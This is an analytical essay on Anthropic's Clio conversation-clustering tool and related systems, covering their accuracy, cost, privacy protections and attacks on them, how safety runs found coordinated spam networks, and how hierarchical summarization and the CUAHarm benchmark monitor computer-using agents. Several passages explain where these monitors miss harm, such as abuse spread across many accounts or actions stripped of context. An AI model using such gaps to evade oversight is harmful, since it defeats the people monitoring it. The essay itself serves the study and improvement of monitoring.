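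Clio's standard prompts can also bias cluster titles toward describing harm. The model that writes the summaries is supposed to assume neither good nor bad faith, but the prompts for building the hierarchy state a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that the resulting descriptions sometimes reflect the worst interpretation of the conversations. This makes sense when Clio is used to flag possible abuse, since a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm, but it is a bigger problem when a researcher treats the titles as measurements.

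These problems came up in 2026, when Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. The outside researchers would have had trouble discovering such an error because they saw only the finished categories for Claude traffic.

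### How well the stages work

Tamkin and colleagues had reviewers check the stages separately. The reviewers compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of the conversations were chosen at random, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half. Accuracy was 98% for the flagged half and 93% for the random half, so 93% is the better figure for ordinary traffic. With only 100 random conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

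Most of the errors were omissions in long conversations that covered several topics. Claude tended to keep the more harmful requests, if there were any, and leave out others. This bias helps catch known kinds of abuse but makes harmless surprises harder to find. If a user spends an hour on a spreadsheet and briefly asks for advice about a divorce, the summary could easily mention only the spreadsheet.

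The reviewers checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. The mistakes were often subtle, such as a request to analyze a stock in a cluster about business case studies. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters from random conversations and 96% of the clusters from flagged ones. The inaccurate titles in the flagged group were usually too generic about the type of harm. If errors in summaries and assignments are independent, about 10% of ordinary conversations would have a faulty summary, the wrong cluster or both (1 − 0.93 × 0.97 ≈ 0.10).

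This review is closer to a test of precision than of recall. A reviewer who reads a cluster can spot the conversations that don't belong in it, but not the similar conversations that k-means put elsewhere. A cluster that held 40 of the thousand bypass letters and nothing else would get a perfect score.

The second kind of test covered most of the pipeline at once. Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and theological questions. Claude generated narrower topics within each category, then prompts and replies, producing 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered them without access to the categories. Claude then assigned each cluster to the best match among the 20 categories. 94% of the conversations ended up in their original category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4%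 in English.

Clio did less well on a set of 19,488 conversations about concerning topics, the kind of material safety staff care most about. It put 84% of them into the right one of 18 categories. Tamkin and colleagues offer two explanations. Claude was evasive about harmful subjects, both when writing the test conversations and when summarizing them. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. Both explanations are plausible, but the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

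The reconstruction test is weak evidence about whether clustering can find unknown unknowns, because Claude received the correct top-level categories before it sorted the clusters. Someone looking for an unlisted behavior wouldn't have the right category to give Claude. The scoring was also coarse. A conversation about pensions would count as correctly placed in a cluster about stock indexes, since both belong to financial planning.

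The mix of conversations was also much more even than in real traffic. Each language had about the same number, and the concerning categories were large. Academic cheating, for example, had 763 conversations, about 4% of its set, while the bypass campaign made up 0.1% of its week's traffic. A method could score 94% on a test like this and still miss every behavior as rare as the campaign.

Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on the synthetic data without supplying the categories, and judged by inspection that most of the resulting groups were sensible. Software questions, for example, mostly went into one category about software development. But a significant fraction of the geopolitics questions went into a category titled "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The title is accurate, but someone looking for geopolitics questions would probably not open that category.

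### What a run costs

The estimate of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations uses 2024 prices and covers a single facet. Summarizing accounts for $45.00 of it, because Haiku has to read every conversation. The titles cost $3.75 and the hierarchy six cents. The estimate assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), plus 300 tokens of instructions and a summary of 100 tokens:

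100,000 × 1,300 tokens × $0.25 per million = $32.50 for reading
100,000 × 100 tokens × $1.25 per million = $12.50 for writing

The price rises almost in proportion to the length of the records. At the same rates, summarizing 100,000 agent logs of 20,000 tokens each would cost about $520. A second facet that needed its own pass through the conversations would cost about as much as the first. The budget limits how many questions an analyst can try, but at $45 per question, thinking of good ones is probably the bigger constraint.

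### Other ways to form the groups

K-means forms the groups first, and a model names them afterwards. In TnT-LLM and LLooM, a language model first drafts categories from a sample, and the tool then sorts the texts into them. An analyst can read a written category and edit it if they disagree, which is hard to do with a cluster boundary in 768 dimensions. But the sample may contain too few examples of a rare behavior for the model to draft a category for it. In a sample of 2,000 conversations from the week of the bypass campaign, only about two would be campaign letters.

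Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN group embeddings in dense regions and leave the rest unassigned. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, though other settings, such as minimum cluster size, still affect the result. These methods suit data with clear gaps between clusters, but there are few such gaps between types of conversation. Tamkin and colleagues tried using HDBSCAN to build their hierarchy and found the results worse than Claude's.

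In *RAILS* (2026), Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski of Zendesk, a customer-support company, go further and let a language model make every group assignment. Zendesk used HDBSCAN to sort support tickets by topic, but the topics changed between runs, and nobody could easily explain why a ticket had landed in a particular group.

RAILS keeps a growing pool of labels and processes tickets in batches of 15. For each ticket, it retrieves the five existing labels with the most similar embeddings. The language model then reuses one of them, writes a new label, or marks the ticket as noise if it has no real content. If a new label is very similar to an existing one, RAILS merges the two. RAILS processes one batch at a time at first and gradually increases to 15 batches at once, so that the first batches can establish labels for the common topics before many copies of the model generate their own. Each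 weekly run starts with the previous week's labels.

On six public datasets with known categories, RAILS with Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned 59.3% of texts correctly on average. K-means averaged 36.2%, even though it was given the true number of clusters, and HDBSCAN averaged 23.5%. RAILS had an advantage because Oliya and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each dataset with examples of how specific the labels should be. On one dataset of requests to voice assistants, RAILS scored 60.4% with Sonnet but 47.8% with the cheaper Amazon Nova Lite, which was below k-means (55.2%).

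These scores don't carry over directly to Clio. In this comparison, k-means clustered embeddings of the original texts, while Clio first has a model summarize each conversation from a chosen angle. Clio also uses thousands of clusters, compared with 18 to 102 here.

Zendesk uses Nova Lite in production, at an estimated $1.08 per 100,000 tickets. On about 110,000 tickets from each of four businesses, RAILS assigned a topic to at least 93%, while HDBSCAN left 34% to 40% of tickets without one at three of the businesses. RAILS also matched a set of reference labels better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote those labels, so the result doesn't show agreement with people.

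Because the pool of labels is permanent, an analyst could look each week at the labels the model has just added, which would be a short list of candidates for unexpected behavior. A fresh k-means run offers no such list, because all of its clusters are new. But the model reused a retrieved label for about 90% of the tickets, and the merging step absorbed about 78% of the labels it invented, so a new kind of request that resembles an old one could be given the old label. RAILS also never splits or retires a label, so an early label that is too broad stays that way unless someone adds a separate maintenance step.

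### Versions outside Anthropic

Several people have rebuilt Clio from the published description. Phylliida (2025), in *Show HN*, announced an open-source version for models that run on a user's own hardware, and published its results on about 400,000 conversations with the small open model Qwen 3 8B. *Kura*, by the developer jxnl, is a similar open-source library for companies that want to understand their own chatbot's users. The tutorial *Using Language Models to make sense of Chat Data* points out that Anthropic withholds its values for k. Anyone who rebuilds the tool therefore has to choose their own, and their clusters may be broader or narrower than Anthropic's.

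*SHIP* (2026) describes Urania, a 2025 system by Liu and colleagues, as a version of Clio with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the results. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds random noise to the counts, and selects the keywords with the highest noisy counts. The noise has little effect on a word that occurs in hundreds of conversations, but it can outweigh the count of a word that occurs in five, so rare words may not appear in the output.

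Outside researchers have so far tested Clio's privacy more than the accuracy of its clusters. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz rebuilt Clio's main stages in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) and concluded that its layered privacy protections are insufficient against a deliberate attack. Accuracy is easier to check in Phylliida's version, because a reader can open the WildChat conversations behind a cluster and compare them with its title.

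## Why rare behavior disappears from clusters

Clustering depends on repetition, so it works poorly for behavior that rarely repeats. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is "not useful" for finding rare behavior, even if a single case could do serious harm. A classifier can catch a single severe case, but only if somebody has already written a category for it. Both methods can therefore miss rare behavior that nobody has listed.

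### Ten conversations in a million

Suppose that in one conversation out of 100,000, someone who can't afford the next packet of a prescribed medicine asks the chatbot how few tablets they can get by on. The question breaks no usage policy, and the company never thought to look for it. But the company would want to know about it, because a bad answer could put someone in hospital.

If a behavior has frequency p, a sample of n conversations should contain about np cases. For a million conversations, that is

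np = 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

A sample of this size would almost certainly include at least one case, since the chance of none is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. The outside groups that Anthropic admitted in 2026 studied only about 250,000 conversations each, so each group could expect 2.5 cases and would have an 8% chance of getting none.

Clio can lose some of the ten when it summarizes them. People might mention the tablets near the end of a long conversation about their household budget, and Clio's summaries of long conversations sometimes leave out a topic. If the summaries leave out the tablets in four of the ten, Clio will then treat those four as ordinary budgeting conversations, because it computes the embedding from the summary.

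The other six have to compete for a cluster. Splitting a cluster of N conversations into groups of m and N − m, whose averages are a distance D apart, reduces J, the total squared distance that k-means tries to minimize, by

m(N − m)/N × D².

In a cluster of 100 conversations, separating out six reduces J by 5.6 D², while splitting the cluster in half reduces it by 25 D². The six would have to be about twice as far from the rest as the two halves are from each other to reduce J by the same amount. They probably aren't that far away, because a question about skipping tablets resembles the many ordinary questions about doses and missed pills. K-means might put four of the six with those questions and two with questions about the cost of healthcare.

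The cluster of dose questions then needs a title that reflects most of its contents, so "Answer questions about medication doses" would be correct even if Claude saw all four rationing questions. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a known weakness, where a diverse cluster gets a broad label that obscures an important subtopic.

Even if k-means had given the six their own cluster, with a title about rationing medicine, Clio would still delete it in a research run with an aggregation threshold of 50 accounts. All ten cases together would reach only a fifth of that threshold. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, although Annamalai and colleagues also use 50 chats as an example of a minimum size.

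The last filter is a model that reads each cluster's title and description and removes any cluster that reveals private information. Clio's definition of private information covers small groups as well as individuals, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Rare patterns often come from such groups. If the people rationing tablets had all lost their health insurance when one small employer closed, their cluster might survive only if its title left out that cause. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy measures may hide important clusters, including some about public figures and organizations.

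### How large a sample would help

The obvious remedy is to analyze more conversations. An analyst needs n = T/p conversations to expect T cases of a behavior with frequency p. If T = 50 and p = 1/100,000, n is five million. Because the actual number of cases varies by chance, five million conversations give only about an even chance of finding at least 50. A 95% chance requires about 6.2 million conversations, enough to expect 62 cases.

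| Frequency | Cases in 1 million | Sample for 50 expected cases | Sample for a 95% chance of at least 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 62,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 500,000 | 620,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 million | 6.2 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 50 million | 62 million |

By comparison, Tamkin and colleagues' comparison of languages used about 2.3 million conversations, which would contain roughly 23 of the medicine cases.

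These figures assume that every case comes from a different account and that all the cases land in the same cluster. If only a share s of them land there, the sample must grow to T/(ps). In the example, four of the ten cases reached the dose cluster, so s is 0.4 and the required sample is 12.5 million. At Clio's 2024 prices, that would cost about $6,100, which a large AI company can easily afford.

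A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of absorption, however. With k clusters, the average cluster holds n/k conversations, and the rare pattern's size relative to it is

np / (n/k) = pk.

With 10,000 clusters, the medicine cases amount to a tenth of an average cluster whether the sample is one million or ten million, because the number of cases and the average cluster size both grow in proportion to the sample. For the pattern to be as large as an average cluster, k has to be about 1/p, or 100,000. Titles for that many clusters would cost about $375, but an analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need 35 working days to read them. The hierarchy is meant to spare analysts this work by grouping the clusters under broader titles.

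Narrowing the sample works better because it raises p. If 2% of conversations are about health and the analyst keeps only those, the medicine cases rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000. Then 2,000 clusters are enough, and one person can read 2,000 titles in under six hours. But the analyst has to suspect that the health conversations contain something worth finding. The filter also has to classify a budgeting conversation with one question about pills as a health conversation.

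### The conversations that fit nowhere

K-means puts every conversation into a cluster, but HDBSCAN leaves those with too few close neighbors unassigned. When Oliya and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on Zendesk support tickets from four businesses, it left 34% to 40% of the tickets unassigned at three of them, or roughly 37,000 to 44,000 tickets per business.

Zendesk wants a topic for nearly every ticket because it uses the topics to find gaps in help pages and write new articles. Tickets in the unassigned bucket don't help with that, though most of them contain real requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled only 3% to 11% of a smaller sample of emails from the same three businesses as having no real content. If those shares hold for all the tickets, at least two-thirds of each business's bucket consisted of real requests, even if every empty ticket landed there. Oliya and colleagues describe the bucket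 as a mixture of empty tickets and tickets whose embeddings lie in regions with few other tickets.

A request unlike any other should end up in the bucket, but the bucket is so large that such requests are still rare in it. Suppose that 11 of 110,000 tickets are about a new problem and that all 11 land in a bucket of 40,000. Their frequency rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,600, so an analyst who reads tickets at random from the bucket finds them less than three times as fast as one who reads at random from all the tickets.

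Zendesk had also set HDBSCAN to accept clusters as small as five tickets. Eleven tickets with very similar embeddings would probably have formed a cluster, so the new problems left in the bucket are mostly ones that customers describe in different ways or that only one or two customers have. Rare requests that resemble common ones wouldn't be in the bucket either. The medicine questions lie close to a dense group of ordinary dose questions, and HDBSCAN could easily put them in that group, as k-means did.

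So the bucket is worth analyzing again, but it makes a poor shortlist. An analyst could remove the empty tickets, summarize the rest with a different question and cluster them again. Tickets that look unrelated when grouped by product might share a complaint. Comparing the buckets from successive weeks could also help, because a growing problem should eventually have enough similar tickets to form a cluster.

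RAILS, which replaced HDBSCAN at Zendesk, has a much smaller noise bucket because it reserves the "noise" label for tickets without content. It also matched the reference labels for empty tickets much better, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as a perfect result) of 0.43 against 0.06 for HDBSCAN. But Oliya and colleagues have seen weaker models label tickets as noise because the tickets were not in English. Anyone who discarded the bucket unread would then miss a group of customers just because of their language.

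If a chatbot conversation isn't assigned to a group, a system that shows analysts only groups won't show it to them. Somebody with permission to read individual conversations has to look at the unassigned ones one at a time.

### Why small groups stay hidden

A cluster of three conversations might be titled "Draft a complaint about the owner of a rural veterinary practice". The title contains no names, but an employee of such a practice might well guess who wrote one of the complaints. If the same title covered 50 people at many practices, it would reveal much less about any of them. Counting accounts as well as conversations matters because one person with a rare illness could easily have 60 conversations about it.

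Clio's threshold is one of four privacy layers. The others are instructions to keep private details out of summaries, similar instructions for titles, and an automated auditor that checks the finished clusters. In Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. Anthropic had checked the auditor on 1,237 examples, about half of them with invented private details, and it was right on 98%.

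*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how easily a much cruder system leaks private information. The test used 3,000 synthetic conversations, some containing made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings. Software clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples. Planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. None appeared when clusters had to contain at least 25 conversations and software removed recognizable identifiers.

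The safeguards reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 clusters that the threshold hid made up 41% of the total but held only about 7% of the planted strings. Since Mehta planted the strings at random, those clusters probably held about 7% of the conversations too. An analyst studying common uses would hardly notice the loss, but one looking for unusual uses would miss a large part of them.

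The threshold also probably didn't provide most of the protection. Fifty clusters leaked without safeguards, and the threshold removed only 22. If the clusters and quotations were otherwise the same, at least 28 leaking clusters were large enough to pass, and only the removal of identifiers stopped those leaks. Mehta didn't test the two safeguards separately. The test was also easy for the removal step, which had patterns for the planted strings. He notes that such patterns miss descriptions that identify someone without a name or number.

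Clio rewrites conversations instead of quoting them, which should prevent most accidental leaks of this kind. Annamalai and colleagues studied deliberate attacks. In their rebuilt copy of Clio, private details from synthetic medical conversations could pass through every privacy layer and reach the published summaries, and automated auditing failed to detect major leaks. They reported the problem to Anthropic, which questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. The company said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio.

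Anthropic later commissioned an outside privacy audit for the 2026 pilot with external researchers, and the auditors could not reidentify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker with the abilities and motives they had in mind. Neither test measures how often ordinary use of Clio exposes people, but both make it harder to argue for smaller thresholds or more detailed titles, which would help an analyst find rare behavior.

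### What a formal guarantee costs

Annamalai and colleagues favor the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy over more layers of filtering. For two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible results, the analysis M has to satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and the report has a 0.1% chance of mentioning medicine rationing when nobody has asked about it. If one person asks, the chance rises to at most about 0.27%. A system with a strong guarantee like this can't reliably report a single case, however alarming.

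Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) builds this guarantee into a pipeline like Clio's. It finds cluster centers with a noisy version of k-means, skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold, and adds noise to keyword counts. The keywords come from a fixed list of about 200, with up to five per sampled conversation, and a language model writes each cluster's description from the selected keywords alone.

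The noise does the most damage in small clusters. At the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, it typically changes a keyword's count by about seven. In a cluster of ten conversations that all match one keyword, that keyword's true count is ten. But of 200 keywords that match none of the conversations, about 15 would still get a count of ten or more by chance, so the cluster's description could be about almost anything. In a cluster of 150, the true keyword's count would far exceed the noise.

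Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's.

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | none | none | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
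| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. By the pk rule, the frequency a behavior would need to be as large as an average cluster rose from about 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 300. Even the strictest setting isn't very strict. Its total ε, including the parts used for cluster sizes and the keyword list, is about 5, so in the worst case one conversation could still change the probability of a result by a factor of about 148.

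At the first step down the table, the number of summaries fell by only 11%, from about 3,700 to 3,300, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically excludes some types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Rare topics are the most likely to be excluded, because a rare topic may have only one cluster to lose, while a common topic may have dozens.

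Language models that judged the summaries nevertheless preferred Urania's to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. The judges compared summaries for a random sample of conversations, most of which would belong to common topics, so the loss of rare topics would barely affect the result. Both systems also scored below 1.4 out of 5 when rated separately, so the judges were choosing between two weak options.

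Some of the private summaries were plainly worse. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice such losses more than the model judges did. Google has since used Urania on real requests to its image model Nano Banana, and *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) cites the model judges' preference as evidence of the method's quality. That evidence may be good enough for common image requests, but it provides little information about how well the method handles rare ones.

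Asking more questions raises the cost again. *SHIP*, a later Google system, lets a language model propose categories and keeps those whose noisy count passes a threshold of

τ = 1 + σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ),

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 10 and δ is one in a million, τ is about 49. SHIP divides its privacy budget equally among the attributes it studies and the levels of its hierarchy. Four attributes instead of one would double σ and raise τ to about 100, so a category with 70 conversations would survive if the analyst asked one question and probably disappear if the analyst asked four.

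SHIP partly makes up for this by having a model suggest additional categories from general knowledge, without seeing the conversations. SHIP then sorts the conversations into the combined list. This can recover a rare but predictable category, such as an uncommon illness in a set of medical chats. It's much less likely to help with behavior nobody anticipated, since the model has to propose the category without seeing any examples. Analysts also have to give SHIP their questions in advance, because it chooses its attributes to fit them.

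### The version that can catch abusers

Anthropic avoids part of this loss by running Clio in two ways. Research runs use all four privacy layers. Safety runs drop the aggregation thresholds and the automated auditor, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorized employees may see these results. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team can read its conversations. Safety runs also cover some API traffic, but they exclude certain accounts, such as those of trusted organizations whose agreements forbid Anthropic from keeping their data.

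Catching abusers requires a version of Clio with weaker privacy protections than the research version, because an enforcement team has to know which accounts to close and the research version is designed to hide that. Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster would also remove a cluster of 10,000 abusive conversations if they all came from one account.

Dropping the threshold recovers only patterns that formed their own small cluster. Tamkin and colleagues mention no change to the summaries or to k-means in safety runs. The four medicine cases whose summaries mention only a budget would still be missing, and the other six would still be in clusters with titles about doses and healthcare costs. A safety analyst could open those clusters and read the conversations, but would need a reason to choose them from thousands of others.

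The best argument for separate research and safety runs is that they have different readers. Anthropic publishes findings from research runs and shares them with outsiders, so a leak could reach anyone. Safety runs have few readers, and Anthropic can restrict their access. Making research runs as detailed as safety runs would expose many people who had done nothing wrong. If safety runs used the research thresholds, abusers could escape notice by keeping each operation small. Anthropic also doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a cluster. This is sensible because if a suspicious cluster contained 100 accounts with one conversation each, about three would be there by mistake at Clio's average error rate.

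The main objection is that users have the least protection in the runs that examine them most closely. They have to trust Anthropic's access rules, and outsiders can't easily check whether staff follow them. "Safety" can also be interpreted broadly, and a tool that links sensitive topics to accounts could serve other purposes if Anthropic changed its policy or a government demanded the results. Civil society experts raised the question of government access when Anthropic consulted them about Clio. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive. Mehta warns that people may stop asking about mental health or domestic violence if they fear their questions could appear in published analyses. Knowing that staff can trace a conversation could also deter them.

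On balance, separate versions seem better than a single compromise, which would probably expose too much for research and hide too much for enforcement. But with separate versions, both teams could miss rare behavior that breaks no rules. Research analysts can't see a cluster of six people rationing their medicine, and safety staff can see it but are mainly looking for violations. Anthropic could reduce this problem by asking the safety team to pass on small clusters that suggest a danger to users, with identifying details removed. The safety team would still have to recognize the danger when the cluster contains only six polite questions about tablets.

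## Finding coordinated spam across many accounts

Clustering is better at finding spam than rare behavior, because spammers have to repeat themselves to make money. Someone who wants to push a website up the search rankings might need thousands of similar texts and might spread the work over many accounts. Each account is then inconspicuous, but the texts still resemble one another.

### Why coordination doesn't show in single conversations

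A classifier that scores one conversation at a time gives the same score to a fake letter about a bypass and an identical letter from a real resident. More training can't fix this, because the evidence of a campaign is in other conversations.

A provider could get around this by giving the classifier an extra input, such as the number of other accounts that made a similar request that week. The classifier could also score whole accounts or whole clusters. But a program has to compare the conversations with one another first, and a million conversations form

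1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion

pairs. K-means needs far fewer comparisons because it compares each conversation only with the cluster centers. With 10,000 clusters, one round takes 10 billion comparisons, a fiftieth as many.

Similar requests from many accounts can be innocent. Thirty students might paste the same homework question, or a charity might give its members talking points for letters about a proposed bypass. A cluster shows that the requests are similar, but investigators need further evidence to show that one operator controls the accounts.

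### Three networks that Clio found

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases from Claude's free and Pro traffic. Anthropic found them in safety runs, which omit the aggregation thresholds. Authorized staff then reviewed each suspicious cluster.

In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Website owners often ask for keywords, and none of the conversations broke Anthropic's Usage Policy. Investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and removed them. The paper doesn't give the evidence for that conclusion.

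Platformer adds that the network appeared on Clio's map as an "island", apart from the more popular topics. Its accounts did almost nothing except ask for keywords. Anthropic already had spam classifiers and lists of words that spammers often use, but it found the network through Clio. Miles McCain, one of Clio's developers, told Platformer that generating keywords for a blog is fine and becomes a problem when someone does it "across tons of accounts, abusively, for free". Part of the offense therefore seems to have been using many free accounts, which a provider might also notice without reading the conversations.

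In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to get Claude to take part in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic bans explicit content, so a classifier could in principle have flagged these conversations one by one. But Anthropic doesn't generally close an account for a single violation of this rule. It removed these accounts because investigators found they were coordinated.

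Unconnected people can also send an identical prompt after copying it from a forum, and Tamkin and colleagues don't explain how investigators ruled this out. They also don't say which facet the run used. Clio's usual summary of the user's request would mention role-play but omit most of the prompt's structure, so the shared structure may have become clear only when a reviewer opened the conversations.

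The remaining case involved heavy traffic from only "several accounts". Clio's results suggested that the accounts were violating certain policies, and investigators found that they were reselling access to Claude. The paper doesn't name the policies or describe what the conversations had in common. If the volume was the main clue, a daily list of the busiest accounts might have been enough to find them. A single flag can also expose a reseller, as it did in the May 2026 biological case in Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*.

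Tamkin and colleagues don't give the number of accounts or conversations in any of the three cases. They also don't say how many other suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, which matters more for judging the method. If reviewers found the three networks by opening five clusters, Clio is an excellent source of leads, but if they opened 500, they spent most of their effort reading the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

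According to the paper, some of the suspicious clusters found in the months before the 2024 US elections led to further Clio runs, limited manual review and account removals. Although the search was open-ended, most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already banned.

### Summarizing everything an account does

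Hierarchical summarization looks for patterns within an account. Sumers and colleagues built it to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer, which Anthropic launched in October 2024, and described it in February 2025. Suppose a click farm uses one account to have Claude click on an advertisement 300 times in a day, in 300 separate interactions. The system would handle them in four steps:

1. A model summarizes each interaction separately. It reads the prompt and Claude's response, including any images, and records the user's intent, any real-world outcome and details such as the language. This can reduce hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred.
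2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the account. The report breaks the activity down by type, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model assigns the account to a harm tier, using definitions and examples in its instructions. Staff use the tiers to decide which accounts to review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

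The first step would produce 300 summaries, each describing a harmless-looking click on a web page. The report on the account would show that the account did nothing else all day, which is hard to explain as website testing. The summaries also make the task small enough for a model to handle. If each interaction has 50,000 tokens and each summary has 300, the model reads 90,000 tokens in the second step instead of 15 million.

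Hierarchical summarization works less well if the click farm spreads 300 clicks across 300 accounts. Each account's summary would then describe a single click, and none would look suspicious. A provider could combine summaries from several accounts, but it would first need a reason to think the accounts were linked. Clio can group the clicks without such a reason, though it retains less detail about each user. Sumers and colleagues therefore use Clio to find patterns across many users and hierarchical summarization to examine individual users more closely.

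Anthropic divided the work between classifiers and summaries in a similar way. At launch, it used classifiers and instructions to Claude to prevent harms it had anticipated, such as the creation of social media accounts. It used the summaries to find other harms, and they could show where a new classifier was worth building.

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team checked summaries of single interactions against the originals, which came from red-teaming and real use. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. The 96% includes summaries rated only "mostly" accurate, and the post doesn't give the sample size. At that rate, about 12 of the 300 click summaries would be seriously inaccurate. The other 288 would still expose the click farm, but one bad summary could hide an account's only dangerous request.

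The evidence for the account reports is weaker. Sumers and colleagues call them "highly reliable" and say they measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers, but they publish neither figure. Even a published recall figure would be hard to interpret, because reviewers started with the report and opened the interactions only if it suggested a violation. If the report omitted the harm, the reviewer would probably call the account harmless, and the missed case would be counted as correct.

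The click farm in the post is also only an illustration. Apart from the work of known red-teamers, the most harmful behavior Sumers and colleagues report is a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### An independent test

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested hierarchical summarization on single harmful tasks. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced CUAHarm, a benchmark that includes 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or adding a hidden user with full privileges. AI agents attempted the tasks in an isolated environment, while a language model monitor judged whether each task was malicious.

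The first version of the paper concluded that hierarchical summarization improved detection by no more than 4%. That figure comes from a 3.9 percentage point improvement when Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitored agents running on the same model. This is a difference of two tasks out of 52, which could easily be chance.

A later version, from September 2025, adds newer models and reports better results, with improvements of up to 13%, or about seven tasks, and larger gains for the stronger monitor. Ordinary step-by-step monitoring caught 77% of malicious tasks on average across all combinations of agent and monitor in that version. With a better model, the technique can therefore do more than the early result showed, but even an extra 13 points on that average would leave about one in ten malicious tasks undetected.

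These figures cover only malicious tasks, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. Each run is a single task that is harmful by itself and has at most 15 steps by default, whereas a click farm consists of hundreds of individually harmless tasks. The benchmark can show whether summaries help a model follow a series of actions, but it doesn't test whether they reveal harm that appears only when many tasks are considered together.

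It does show that actions can be misjudged without their context. In one task, the agent copied photos to an upload folder. The commands looked like ordinary file management, and a monitor that saw only the commands classified them as harmless. A monitor that could also read the agent's reasoning flagged the copying because it was meant to be stealthy. A monitor reading about 300 clicks might have no such reasoning to use, because a click farm doesn't need to tell Claude what the clicks are for.

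### Whether simpler signals would have been enough

Tamkin and colleagues argue that Clio caught abuse that simpler tools would have missed. Their support for this is one sentence, which states that several of the networks used formats that would have evaded simpler string matching, or comparing the text itself. They don't say which networks these were or report a test. Three invented requests show why the claim is plausible:

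- A: "Write a letter against the new bypass as a worried resident."
- B: "Draft a note opposing the planned ring road from a concerned homeowner."
- C: "Write a letter against the new library as a worried parent."

A standard measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

A and B share only "a" and "the" out of 19 words, so their similarity is 0.11. A and C share 8 of 12 words, so theirs is 0.67. String matching would group A with C, even though A and B oppose the same road. An embedding should place A closer to B than to C because it reflects meaning more than wording.

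But string matching should do well when prompts on different subjects share the same wording, as they might in the role-play network, where the prompt structure was identical. Searching for a known phrase would work only if somebody already had a copy of the shared text. A near-duplicate search doesn't need one because it compares the texts with one another, and it avoids the model-written summaries that account for most of Clio's cost. Tamkin and colleagues don't say which kind of search they had in mind.

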